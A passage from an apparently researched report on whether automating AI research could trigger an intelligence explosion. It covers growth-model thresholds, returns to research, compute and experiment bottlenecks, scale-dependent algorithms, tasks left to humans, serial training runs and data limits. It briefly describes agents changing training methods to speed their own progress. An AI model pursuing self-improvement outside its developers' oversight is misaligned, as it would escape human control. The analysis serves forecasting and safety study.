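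In the growth model, λ is the strength of the feedback and β is the rate of hardening, so Burtsev's number equals χ*r*. In the worked example, *r* is 1.39, so acceleration requires more than 72 percent of each gain to get through. This can happen with people still in the process. A company whose staff quickly test and adopt good ideas from AI could have a higher χ than one whose autonomous agents produce work that nobody can use.

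Cycle time also limits how fast improvements compound. The effect of a small extra improvement can grow by at most a factor of Burtsev's number during each development cycle, however much research a company does. If that number is 1.39 and a cycle takes six months, the effect grows by at most 39 percent every six months.

Burtsev also shows that researchers can't tell from the speed of progress alone whether improvements are compounding. A company that doubles its budget moves faster, but this does not by itself change how strongly one improvement feeds into the next. A loop that has just passed the threshold amplifies so slowly at first that it looks like ordinary progress. Researchers would have to measure how much each generation adds to research productivity and how much harder the next improvement has become.

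Several companies can pass the threshold together even if none could do so alone. Suppose two companies each have an internal reproduction number of 0.7, and each company's improvements feed into the other's research with a strength of 0.4. Their combined reproduction number is 1.1, so their joint progress accelerates. This fits Hanson's picture of improvement spread across an economy, but it means that spreading the work widely does not rule out an explosion.

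### Thorstad's case against sustained acceleration

The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that nobody has justified the growth assumptions behind the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, he considers this claim extraordinary and thinks it needs extraordinary evidence. Without such evidence, he thinks it is unlikely to be true, partly because innovations tend to become harder to find.

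Growing difficulty alone does not defeat the claim, as the example of chips shows. Research effort can grow faster than difficulty, and full automation would give it a new way to grow. Thorstad's argument, which he directs mainly at Chalmers and Bostrom, is stronger against those who simply assume that returns will stay high.

Chalmers defended high returns with the example of Alan Turing, who was somewhat better at design than an average person but helped produce the computer, while the average person designed nothing comparable. A small difference in design ability thus led to a large difference in results. Thorstad objects that this is a single data point from the infancy of computing, when many easy discoveries remained. It cannot show that returns would stay high through a long series of improvements.

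Better evidence now exists, but it does not fully answer the objection. One study of language models found that the training compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months from 2012 to 2023. That is about 15 doublings of efficiency, and the tenfold speed-up in the worked example needs only nine. The acceleration could transform AI research without lasting forever. But growing numbers of people and chips supported those 15 doublings, and the next nine might be harder. Ord shows that no finite record of growth can establish that a process will continue to a singularity.

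Thorstad also doubts that intelligence grows in proportion to the resources behind it. The figures in one *Summary* of the paper imply that computers would now be 33 million times more intelligent than they were fifty years ago if their intelligence had kept pace with hardware. This sounds absurd, but it is unclear what "33 million times more intelligent" would mean. Ord gives the example of chess programs. Their ratings have risen roughly linearly, but their odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially, and neither scale is obviously the right one.

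The growth model avoids this problem by counting research output instead of intelligence, but a version of Thorstad's doubt still applies to *E* = *kA*. If effective labour grows only with the square root of software quality, *A* has to quadruple for *E* to double, and acceleration requires an *r* above 2 instead of above 1. None of Ho and Whitfill's three central estimates is that high, though all three intervals extend above 2.

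### Two conditions instead of one

In the growth model, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli drops this assumption and divides AI research into many tasks, of which AI can do a growing share (capability) with a growing output per chip (efficiency). The tasks complement each other, so a surplus of one makes up only partly for a shortage of another. With chips and human staff fixed, progress keeps accelerating only if both of these are above 1:

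efficiency returns = λη / β

capability returns = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

As before, λ measures the benefit of more research effort and β the growing difficulty of finding ideas. When *A* rises by 1 percent, efficiency rises by η percent and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ percent. Finally, σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another, from 0 (not at all) upwards. The long-run result depends only on the smaller of the two returns.

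If efficiency improves fast enough but the share of tasks AI can do does not, the tasks left to people limit research output. With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 for σ, even unlimited AI labour could raise output at most about sixfold if people still had to do half of the tasks. If they had to do a tenth, the limit would be about 370-fold. The limit keeps rising only if people's share of the tasks keeps shrinking.

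If capability is the only thing that improves fast enough, the machines take on more tasks but their number doesn't grow. Suppose a company employs 1,000 researchers and has enough chips to run the equivalent of 20,000 more. However many tasks the AI learns, the company can't get more than 21,000 researchers' worth of work. Meanwhile, ideas keep getting harder to find, so growth slows.

Tadepalli estimated the returns to efficiency research by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. The result was 1.07, which means that each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. For improvements to compound, each doubling must make AI at least twice as efficient.

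Nobody has a complete list of the tasks in AI research, so Tadepalli measured capability indirectly. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and better software accounted for a little under half of the growth. Tadepalli used the time people took on 96 of METR's tasks to estimate that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. This gives capability returns of 3.45, far above the threshold.

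Both estimates are very uncertain, with 95 percent intervals of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. In 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs within plausible ranges, both conditions held 49 percent of the time. In another 37 percent, only the efficiency condition failed. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are too poor for that.

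The growth rate of efficiency accounts for more of the uncertainty than all the other inputs together. Tadepalli combined four estimates that differ more than tenfold. The highest comes from the falling price of running models at a fixed score on a science test, and would put efficiency returns at 1.36. The lowest counts only the improvements that work equally well at any scale of training, and would put them at about 0.1. Progress would accelerate after each round of research if returns were 1.36, but would soon fade if they were about 0.1.

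The model also leaves out compute for experiments and assumes that people always keep at least a small share of the tasks. It would treat an AI that chose research directions better than any person as merely more efficient at that task, so it may not capture the full effect of outstanding judgement.

The capability estimate may also be too high because METR's tasks are fairly easy to score, and AI tends to master such tasks first. If AI is slower to take over the parts of research that depend on judgement, capability returns will be lower than 3.45. They would have to be less than a third of that figure for capability to become a tighter limit than efficiency.

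## Could a shortage of computing power for experiments stop the loop?

An automated researcher with an idea for a better model still needs computing power to test it. A company could copy software to get a thousand times as many researchers, but it would still need factories to make the chips for their experiments. The loop could therefore stall for lack of chips, even if *r*, the returns to research effort, looked high enough to sustain it during years when companies were adding both people and chips.

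### How much compute goes to experiments

Epoch AI estimated that about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments, which here include all training that did not directly shape a released model. Cunningham and colleagues report that Epoch found similar proportions at Chinese companies in 2026, and they cite a similar estimate for OLMo 3, an openly documented family of models.

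Automated researchers also run on chips, which leaves fewer for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues note that, by OpenAI's account, the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally grew a hundredfold in the first half of 2026.

These figures show that companies value experiments highly, but not how much progress would speed up if companies had more researchers and the same compute for experiments.

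### A thousand times more researchers on the same chips

Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and 100,000 chips for experiments, or 100 chips per researcher. Automation then gives it a million researchers, so ten of them share each chip. If researchers and chips are substitutes, the extra researchers can make up for the scarce chips, for instance by designing each test more carefully. If they are complements, most of the new researchers will spend their time waiting for a chip.

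Economists measure the difference with the elasticity of substitution, σ. (Tadepalli's σ was for research tasks, and this one is for researchers and compute.) A standard formula combines compute *K* and research labour *L* into total research effort:

*F* = (γ*K*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)*L*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ measures how much compute matters relative to labour. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes *K*^γ × *L*^(1−γ). The table shows the increase in research effort when compute stays fixed and the inputs have equal weight.

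| σ | 1,000 times more researchers | 1,000,000 times more researchers | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | no increase | no increase | no increase |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 32 times | 1,000 times | none |
| 2 | 266 times | about 250,000 times | none |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) puts this formula into the growth model that defines *r*. If σ is above 1, compute doesn't change the long-run condition for accelerating progress, which is still that *r* exceeds 1. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI.

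That condition is for acceleration without limit, but an intelligence explosion requires much less. With equal weights, the ceiling is 10 times today's research effort when σ is about 0.77, and 512 times when σ is 0.9. So a σ slightly below 1 would still allow years of progress to happen in months.

A model in Tadepalli (2026), *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, falls between the extremes. It makes software progress proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so σ is 1. A thousand times as many researchers would then speed up progress about 45-fold, and a tenfold speed-up would require about 66 times as many. If a company moved half of its experimental chips to running those researchers, the loss of experimental compute would slow progress by only 27 percent (0.5^0.45 ≈ 0.73).

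Sustained acceleration is harder in this model because only labour grows. It requires *r* to be above 1/0.55, or about 1.82. Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models is 1.89, just above that threshold. A company could therefore get a large speed-up when it first automates its research and still see progress slow down afterwards.

### One set of data, two answers

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices of four companies: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They collected 27 yearly observations, between 2014 and 2024, of staff numbers, wages, the rental price of chips and the compute used for training. Over that time compute became much cheaper relative to wages. A company that can easily replace labour with compute should respond by buying much more compute per employee. In the model, σ is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages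 rise 1 percent relative to the price of compute.

This gave a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so researchers and compute looked like strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then re-estimated σ, this time assuming that researchers need experiments close in size to the best current model because smaller ones are a poor guide to what works at full scale. The relevant input is then the number of frontier-size experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute in a frontier training run. The new estimate was −0.10. The model does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make researchers and experiments perfect complements.

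The answers are opposite because compute became cheaper while frontier-size experiments became more expensive. If compute becomes ten times cheaper while the frontier training run grows a hundredfold, a frontier-size experiment costs ten times as much as before. Meanwhile, the company spends a growing share of its budget on compute. If it needs compute of any kind, it is spending more on something that has become cheaper, as one would expect if compute and staff are substitutes. If it needs frontier-size experiments, it is spending more on something that has become more expensive, presumably because extra staff cannot replace it.

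Better algorithms would not relieve the shortage under the second assumption. They make the experiments and the frontier model more effective by the same factor, so the number of frontier-size experiments does not change.

One result counts against the first estimate. If raw compute were the right input, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed σ, but it changed σ greatly. The first estimate is also sensitive to the method of calculating compute prices, and fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu used a different one. They describe this as qualitatively similar, but it is on the other side of the threshold, about one standard error away.

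The second estimate has a worse problem. Companies rarely publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch's estimate for the same company and year implies that it was nine times training compute. A constant error would matter little, because the method relies on changes over time. But a constant ratio implies that every company could run the same number of frontier-size experiments every year. The data therefore have no variation in that number, which is needed to estimate how well staff can replace such experiments.

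Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. They read the available data as ruling out an explosion driven by software alone if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but nobody knows whether experiments have to grow that fast.

### Improvements that pay off only at large scale

Small experiments are a poor substitute for large ones if the best improvements barely show up in them. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that the most important improvement in recent language models had little effect in small experiments.

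The researchers started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where the gain came from, they trained small models, removed one modern component at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same performance. Most components saved less than half of the compute. Together, the changes they tested gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold, so testing changes one at a time is not enough. Adding other studies' estimates for the improvements they did not test brought the total to about 76-fold, far short of 22,000.

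Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain when they compared designs at several sizes. Before 2017 the standard design for language models was the LSTM, which reads text one piece at a time. The transformer needed about an eighth as much compute as an LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth as much to reach a better one. They estimated by extrapolation that an early transformer was 352 times as efficient as an LSTM at the size of 2023 training runs. A better way of dividing compute between a larger model and more training text multiplied efficiency by another 3.7 at that size. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 percent of the 3,360-fold gain that they could explain.

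This conflicts with Genewein and colleagues' view that most of the gain came from many small changes. It also means some of what researchers measured as progress in algorithms came from larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large models that share one modern design. The models' efficiency appears to rise by 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers, because the modern design is always about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer.

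The study's main weakness is that its models were small, with at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), so the 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation. The study also stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning. Some other improvements do help at small scale. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared public training methods and text collections from 2019 to 2025 in fairly small runs. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, compared with only 3.7 times for changes to the models.

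### When better algorithms have to wait for chips

Cunningham and colleagues show with an extreme case what scale-dependence could do to the loop. Researchers usually set capability *C* equal to effective compute, *A* × *T*, where *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *T* is training compute. Suppose instead that:

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

The term min(*A*, *T*) is the smaller of *A* and *T*, so an algorithm helps only as far as there is enough compute to exploit it. The table shows, in arbitrary units, what happens as algorithms improve.

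| *A* | *C* under the usual assumption, *T* = 100 | *C* in the extreme case, *T* = 100 | *C* in the extreme case, *T* = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 90,000 |

With training compute *T* fixed at 100, capability can't exceed *T*², or 10,000, however good the algorithms become. Automated researchers could keep making discoveries, but these wouldn't produce a better model or better researchers. Once the company had tripled its training compute, it could use the algorithms already discovered, and capability would rise ninefold. A shortage of chips could therefore turn an explosion into a series of jumps, each delayed until new data centres were built.

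Cunningham and colleagues answer their own example by suggesting that companies may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they were planning large runs. A company with a fixed stock of chips would have good reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Nobody knows how many such algorithms exist.

Fixed compute can also be large. A leading company that discovered something like the transformer today could use it at today's scale, and would miss only the extra benefit from later growth in compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that this missing benefit is small, and gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ operations and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. Its 2025 algorithms would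 have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of the larger run, the company trains a model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10²⁵ operations. The 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match that model, so the true gain at fixed compute is 2.5-fold.

On a logarithmic scale, that is about a quarter less progress, and *r* would fall by the same proportion. An *r* of 1.39 would become 1.06, still enough for acceleration, but an *r* of 1.2 would become 0.91, which is too low. Even a correction that Davidson considers small could therefore determine whether progress accelerates. His argument applies best to companies that compare each model with one from a few months or a year earlier. The published estimates of *r* use longer records, over which training runs grew far more than threefold, so they may need a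 larger correction.

### Kaplan's account of recent progress

Anthropic has since disclosed that its training runs are smaller than most outsiders thought. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That figure includes the later stages of training, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out there that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more, since the figure applies only to "most" of the models.

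According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects that as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, progress could speed up even without much larger training runs.

These statements make the extreme case above a less plausible description of the present, because Anthropic kept finding improvements that it could use in fairly modest training runs. They also weaken the idea that experiments must use ever more compute, since an experiment close to the size of the frontier model needs less compute if that model is smaller. But they concern final training runs, which took only a tenth of research compute at OpenAI. A company could run an enormous number of experiments before training a modest model, and Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

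METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli puts AI's own share below half. Tadepalli argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, each chip used for experiments becomes more valuable, so the company has a strong incentive to buy more, and the added chips account for part of the acceleration. Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute from this incentive, but the estimate still shows how easily one could credit AI with progress that also needed more chips.

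### Getting more from each chip

Researchers with a fixed stock of chips could learn more by running smaller experiments. If an experiment a thousandth the size of the frontier model is just as informative as a full-size run, a company can run a thousand of them with the same computing power. Whitfill and Wu show in their model that a constant advantage of this kind, however large, does not change the conditions for an explosion. To escape the bottleneck, automated researchers would have to keep finding ways to make smaller and smaller experiments informative.

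Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs, and that further research could plausibly improve the method. For example, Gundlach and colleagues compared runs of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with size, although no single small run would have revealed the full advantage.

Small runs can also mislead. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI used them to work out how to divide extra compute between a larger model and more training text. They recommended too little text, partly because their models were so small. Researchers at DeepMind corrected the advice in 2022, which produced the 3.7-fold gain described above. An automated laboratory that relied on small runs could make similar mistakes and discover them only after a full-size run.

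Faster code reduces the computing power each experiment needs, but only up to a limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a low-level program that already runs at 50 percent of the chip's maximum efficiency, so it can become at most twice as efficient. The programs that AlphaEvolve discovered cut the training time of language models by just 1 percent.

Better judgement about which experiments to run might save more. If one idea in 20 works, a researcher with no sense of which are promising needs about 20 tests for each success. If better judgement raises the success rate to one in five, the researcher makes four times as many discoveries on the same chips. Perfect judgement would bring at most a 20-fold gain in this example, unless the researcher also had more valuable ideas. AI seems to be improving at such choices. In an Anthropic comparison that Cunningham and colleagues cite,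 Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions about AI research than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the Claude models of 2025.

A single 20-fold gain would be enough to accelerate progress dramatically. A shortage of computing power for experiments is therefore a stronger objection to an explosion that continues for many generations than to one that compresses several years of progress into a single year.

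### An experiment that could settle the matter

An AI company could measure σ directly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute. Cunningham and colleagues propose this experiment but admit it would be expensive, and they suggest using AI labour in place of human labour to save money. The company could spend even less by asking its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

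Doubling is probably too small a change to give a clear answer. The table uses the earlier formula, again with equal weights, to show how much faster a team would work with more researchers and the same compute.

| σ | Twice the researchers | 100 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 1.41 times | 10 times |
| 2 | 1.46 times | 30 times |

No manager could reliably tell a 33 percent gain from a 46 percent one. A hundredfold increase in labour would make the difference obvious, and AI makes such an increase possible for the first time.

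The experiment would also have to test the assumption on which Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ. Some teams could look for improvements to a small model and others for improvements to a model a hundred times larger, with the same range of compute budgets. If the teams working on the larger model needed a hundred times more experimental compute to make the same progress, experiments would have to grow in step with frontier models. If they needed little more, a shortage of chips would be a much weaker constraint. The company should then try the best ideas in a full-size training run, because it has no use for improvements that work only in small models.

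Companies could publish some useful figures without running new experiments. Davidson wants them to report how well their newest algorithms perform with the previous year's training compute. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has begun to report how it divides its compute. Such reports could replace Whitfill and Wu's assumed figure of one third with a measured one. But a company chooses its staff and chips together, so even perfect accounts would leave it unclear how much progress a million automated researchers could make on the chips the company already has.

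## Would slow experiments, missing data or tasks left to humans hold it back?

AI researchers in an automated laboratory could have all the chips they needed and still spend much of their time waiting for a training run that takes months, data that nobody has collected, or a decision that only a person can make. Any of these delays could keep the next generation of AI from arriving quickly, unless AI found a way around it.

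### Tasks left to people

Amdahl's law, which limits the gain from adding processors, also applies to work shared between AI and people. If AI cannot speed up a share *s* of the work, the whole can become at most 1/*s* times as fast. A research project that needs people for 10 percent of the work can become at most ten times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly.

As the human share shrinks, this limit rises slowly at first and then very quickly. Automating half of the work allows at most a twofold speed-up, but going from 90 to 99 percent raises the limit from tenfold to a hundredfold. The middle column of the table follows Amdahl's law, which assumes that extra machine work cannot replace any human work. The last column uses the central estimate from Tadepalli's model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which assumes that extra machine work can partly replace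 human work.

| Share of the work that only people can do | Limit on research output if nothing can replace human work | Limit with Tadepalli's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 370 times |
| 3% | 33 times | 8,000 times |
| 1% | 100 times | 130,000 times |

In both columns, the staff stop doing any task that AI can do, so researchers who used to spend a tenth of their time on the tasks left to humans now spend all of it on them.

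The human share of the work could shrink fast. If AI takes over about 60 percent of the remaining human work with each doubling of its time horizon, as Tadepalli estimated, people who do half of the work today would do about 3 percent of it after three doublings, or 13 months. The Amdahl limit would rise from 2 to 31. The weakest assumption here is that the remaining tasks will be as easy to automate as the earlier ones. Chan and colleagues note that nobody has data on which tasks will stay difficult or how much they would hold back research. A company might also choose to keep some tasks for people, such as deciding whether a new model is safe to use.

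### Weak links

Economists have studied the same problem for whole economies. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, describe essential tasks as "weak links", because the scarcest one limits total output. With two tasks and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, their formula becomes:

output = 1 / (1/*a* + 1/*b*)

Here *a* and *b* are the amounts of each task. If both are 10, output is 5. If *b* stays at 10, raising *a* to 1,000 increases output to only 9.9, and output can't exceed 10 however large *a* gets.

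Tasks left to humans have limited the gains from computers. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that a person with a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but is not 100 million times more productive. People still have to decide which calculation to do and which hypothesis to test.

A fully automated economy would still have bottlenecks. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Aghion, Jones and Jones point out that computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have become only modestly more efficient. Thermodynamics limits how efficient power plants can get, however intelligent their designers are. If an economy needs both calculation and electricity, its growth depends on whichever is harder to improve.

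Jones and Tonetti simulated future economic growth with figures from American economic history. If AI continues the general pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If AI instead makes the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. In both cases automation produces ideas that lead to more automation, and growth explodes only once machines have taken over the last weak links. The figures are preliminary, and Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks industries had automated in each year.

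These results count more against an explosion of the whole economy than against one in AI research. An economy includes building houses and caring for patients, whereas nearly all AI research takes place on computers. Chan and colleagues think companies may well automate AI research before most other work, since it has many clear measures of success and the companies know their own procedures best.

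The results also depend on how essential each task is. Aghion and colleagues show that growth can explode even if people still do half of the tasks in both production and research. This requires that tasks can replace each other somewhat more easily (an elasticity of 1) and that new ideas raise output strongly enough. One step in the published proof was wrong, but the economist Phil Trammell has corrected it.

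Aghion and colleagues also describe how automating part of research could weaken the incentive to fund the rest. Suppose every innovation has a first step that machines can do and a second that needs human researchers. If machines make the first step almost instant, each product becomes obsolete soon after it appears, so nobody can earn much by paying people to do the second step. Human research then dwindles, and growth slows. A leading AI company has some protection against this because it can profit from a new model by using it for its own research before a competitor catches up.

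### Training runs and other steps in sequence

A training run can take three months or more, and Chan and colleagues consider such runs the most important of the slow steps in AI research. If a new generation takes nine months of research and testing and three months of training, infinitely fast researchers would shorten the total from twelve months to three, so new generations would arrive only four times as often.

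A company can avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving the same model in the later stages of training instead of starting from scratch. It can also train for less time and accept a smaller improvement. If its algorithms have become eight times as efficient since the last model, a three-month run gives the new model eight times as much effective compute as the old one. A six-week run gives it four times as much, and an 11-day run gives it the same amount. Several short runs could be better than a long one if each new model helped to design the next. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either method can go.

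More researchers cannot shorten a chain of steps in which each depends on the one before. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds. The usual growth model does not include this limit.

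Trammell therefore adds a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. The limit depends on what he calls parallelization technology, meaning the tools for dividing up research, co-ordinating it and combining the results. A simulator of the robot factory would raise the limit, because engineers could test many changes at the same time. So would better software for managing teams of AI agents. After full automation, there are three possibilities:

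- If the limit rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual model still holds.
- If it rises more slowly than the number of researchers but faster than the technology they are improving, progress still explodes, but later.
- If it rises only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may make progress faster, but progress does not keep accelerating.

This makes estimates of *r*, the returns to research effort, weaker evidence for an explosion. An *r* below 1 would still rule one out, but an *r* above 1 would no longer be enough to produce one. Trammell thinks that parallelization technology usually kept up in the past, when research teams grew slowly. Nobody knows whether it could keep up with a workforce that grew a thousandfold in a few years.

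*AgentRxiv* (2025) gives a small example of the problem. It compared one automated laboratory of AI agents with three that worked in parallel and shared their papers. The single laboratory reached 78.2 percent accuracy after 40 papers, which cost $92, and the three together reached 79.8 percent after 120 papers, which cost about $280. The three made progress sooner, but three times as many papers added only 1.6 percentage points, partly because the laboratories repeated each other's work. The agents ran on models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones might divide the work better.

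Trammell expects the switch from human to AI researchers to bring a large one-off gain in co-ordination, since new copies can start with everything their colleagues know. He also notes that AI can speed up research without adding more agents, such as by developing better judgement. He suggests measuring when extra agents stop helping by giving larger and larger groups the same research problem for a fixed time.

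*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* supports a more optimistic view with a thought experiment about a company that has the same total computing power as a leading laboratory, but fewer researchers and much less time. The paper argues that anyone who expects this company to achieve far less should expect a laboratory with many more researchers, all thinking much faster, to achieve far more. The comparison gives good reason to think that researchers and time matter at today's scale. But returns can diminish, so cutting a laboratory's staff to a tenth could slow its progress badly even if a tenfold increase would help little.

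### How short can a generation become?

If AI could keep shortening every slow step, none of them would limit progress for long. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. Suppose AIs that do research double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total time is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, so computers would become infinitely fast by the end of the fourth year.

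Ord showed that a process made of separate generations can reach infinity if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to an infinite one. Solomonoff's example meets both conditions. If the generations instead took 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on, their total length would grow without limit, and the process would never reach infinity, however large each improvement was. The generations therefore have to shorten quickly enough to keep their total length finite, but the improvements don't have to get larger.

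Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall anywhere near zero. Some improvement loops take only seconds, such as an agent redesigning the software around it, but they change only a tiny part of what makes AI better at research. An agent that kept redesigning this software without changing the model would probably soon run out of improvements. Designing a better main training run takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades.

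Growth could still be extremely fast even if each generation takes some minimum time. Suppose that minimum is three months, and every generation takes exactly that long. If each is twice as good as the last, AI becomes 16 times better in a year. If the gains are instead twofold, fourfold, eightfold and sixteenfold, it becomes 1,024 times better in the first year and, if the gains keep doubling, about 67 million times better in the second. Nobody has shown that gains could grow like this, and Liu and colleagues point out that checking each new generation may take more resources than checking the last. But AI could make years of progress in months with smaller gains than these.

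### Experiments at nature's pace

Some experiments depend on processes that computers can't speed up. If a study has to follow patients for two years, a thousand AI doctors can run a thousand studies at once, but the first results will still take two years. Genewein and colleagues list other examples, including the speed of chemical reactions and the time it takes to move heavy objects. Simulation can replace some experiments, but a new organism or a complicated weather system is too complex to simulate accurately for long.

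The AI researcher Richard Loosemore answered this objection in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, an essay written with Ben Goertzel. Loosemore (2011) argued that a shortage of scientists limits research today, since companies complain that researchers are scarce and expensive but not that nature is too slow. He thought it would be a strange coincidence if research had also reached the physical limit on the speed of experiments, so more scientists, or more intelligent ones, would find faster ways to experiment. For example, an AI might learn from a set of tiny experiments what engineers now learn by waiting for a silicon crystal to grow.

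This is a good reason to expect some experiments to become faster, but it does not show by how much. Loosemore and Goertzel had in mind a hundredfold to thousandfold increase in intelligence, and experiments might become only five times faster before they reached a physical limit. The coincidence is also less strange than it seems, because a well-run laboratory divides its budget between staff and equipment so that an extra dollar does about as much good spent on either, and so it will normally be short of both.

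Slow physical experiments would do little to stop an intelligence explosion that came from software, but they would still delay the resulting AI in any work that required them. A system could become far better than any biologist at planning experiments and still have to wait for cells to grow.

### Running out of text

Language models learn from text that people have written, and developers are using it much faster than people write it. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated that there are about 300 trillion tokens of public human text good enough for training. At the rate of growth they saw, developers would be using all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. Epoch AI's 90 percent confidence interval for this stock is 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. Even a stock ten times as large would last only about two years longer if training sets tripled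 in size every year. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028.

Superhuman systems would also need training data that human text does not contain. People can write good example answers only to problems they can solve, so they may struggle to teach a model that is better than they are.

Villalobos and colleagues saw three ways progress could continue: data generated by AI, skills carried over from fields with plenty of data, and methods that learn more from each example. AI-generated data is already common in mathematics and programming, where models learn from their own attempts after a computer has checked them. Genewein and colleagues think the shortage could slow progress without stopping it, because developers who buy more computing power can also use it to produce more data. Simulations and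 agents that learn by acting in an environment can also supply data. All of these methods need a way to tell good data from bad, so the shortage of text matters most where reliable feedback is also scarce.

The table compares fields by how an AI could find out whether it was right. The waiting times are rough.

| Field | What shows whether an answer is good | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A program that checks formal proofs | Seconds to minutes |
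| Programming | Automatic tests | Seconds to hours |
| AI research | Small training runs, and full-size ones for some ideas | Minutes to months |
| Forecasting | The event itself | Days to years |
| Biology and medicine | Experiments on cells, animals or patients | Days to years |
| Management and public policy | What happens afterwards, with no way to rerun history | Years, and often no clear answer |

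AI research is more like programming than biology. Chan and colleagues observe that agents can change a training method, measure the result and keep whatever speeds up their own progress. This self-improvement could therefore continue after human text ran out, while progress in medicine or management slowed. Ord similarly argues that even unlimited computing power might not make a system better than people in fields where nothing can reliably score its work.

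### Concepts that nobody has written down

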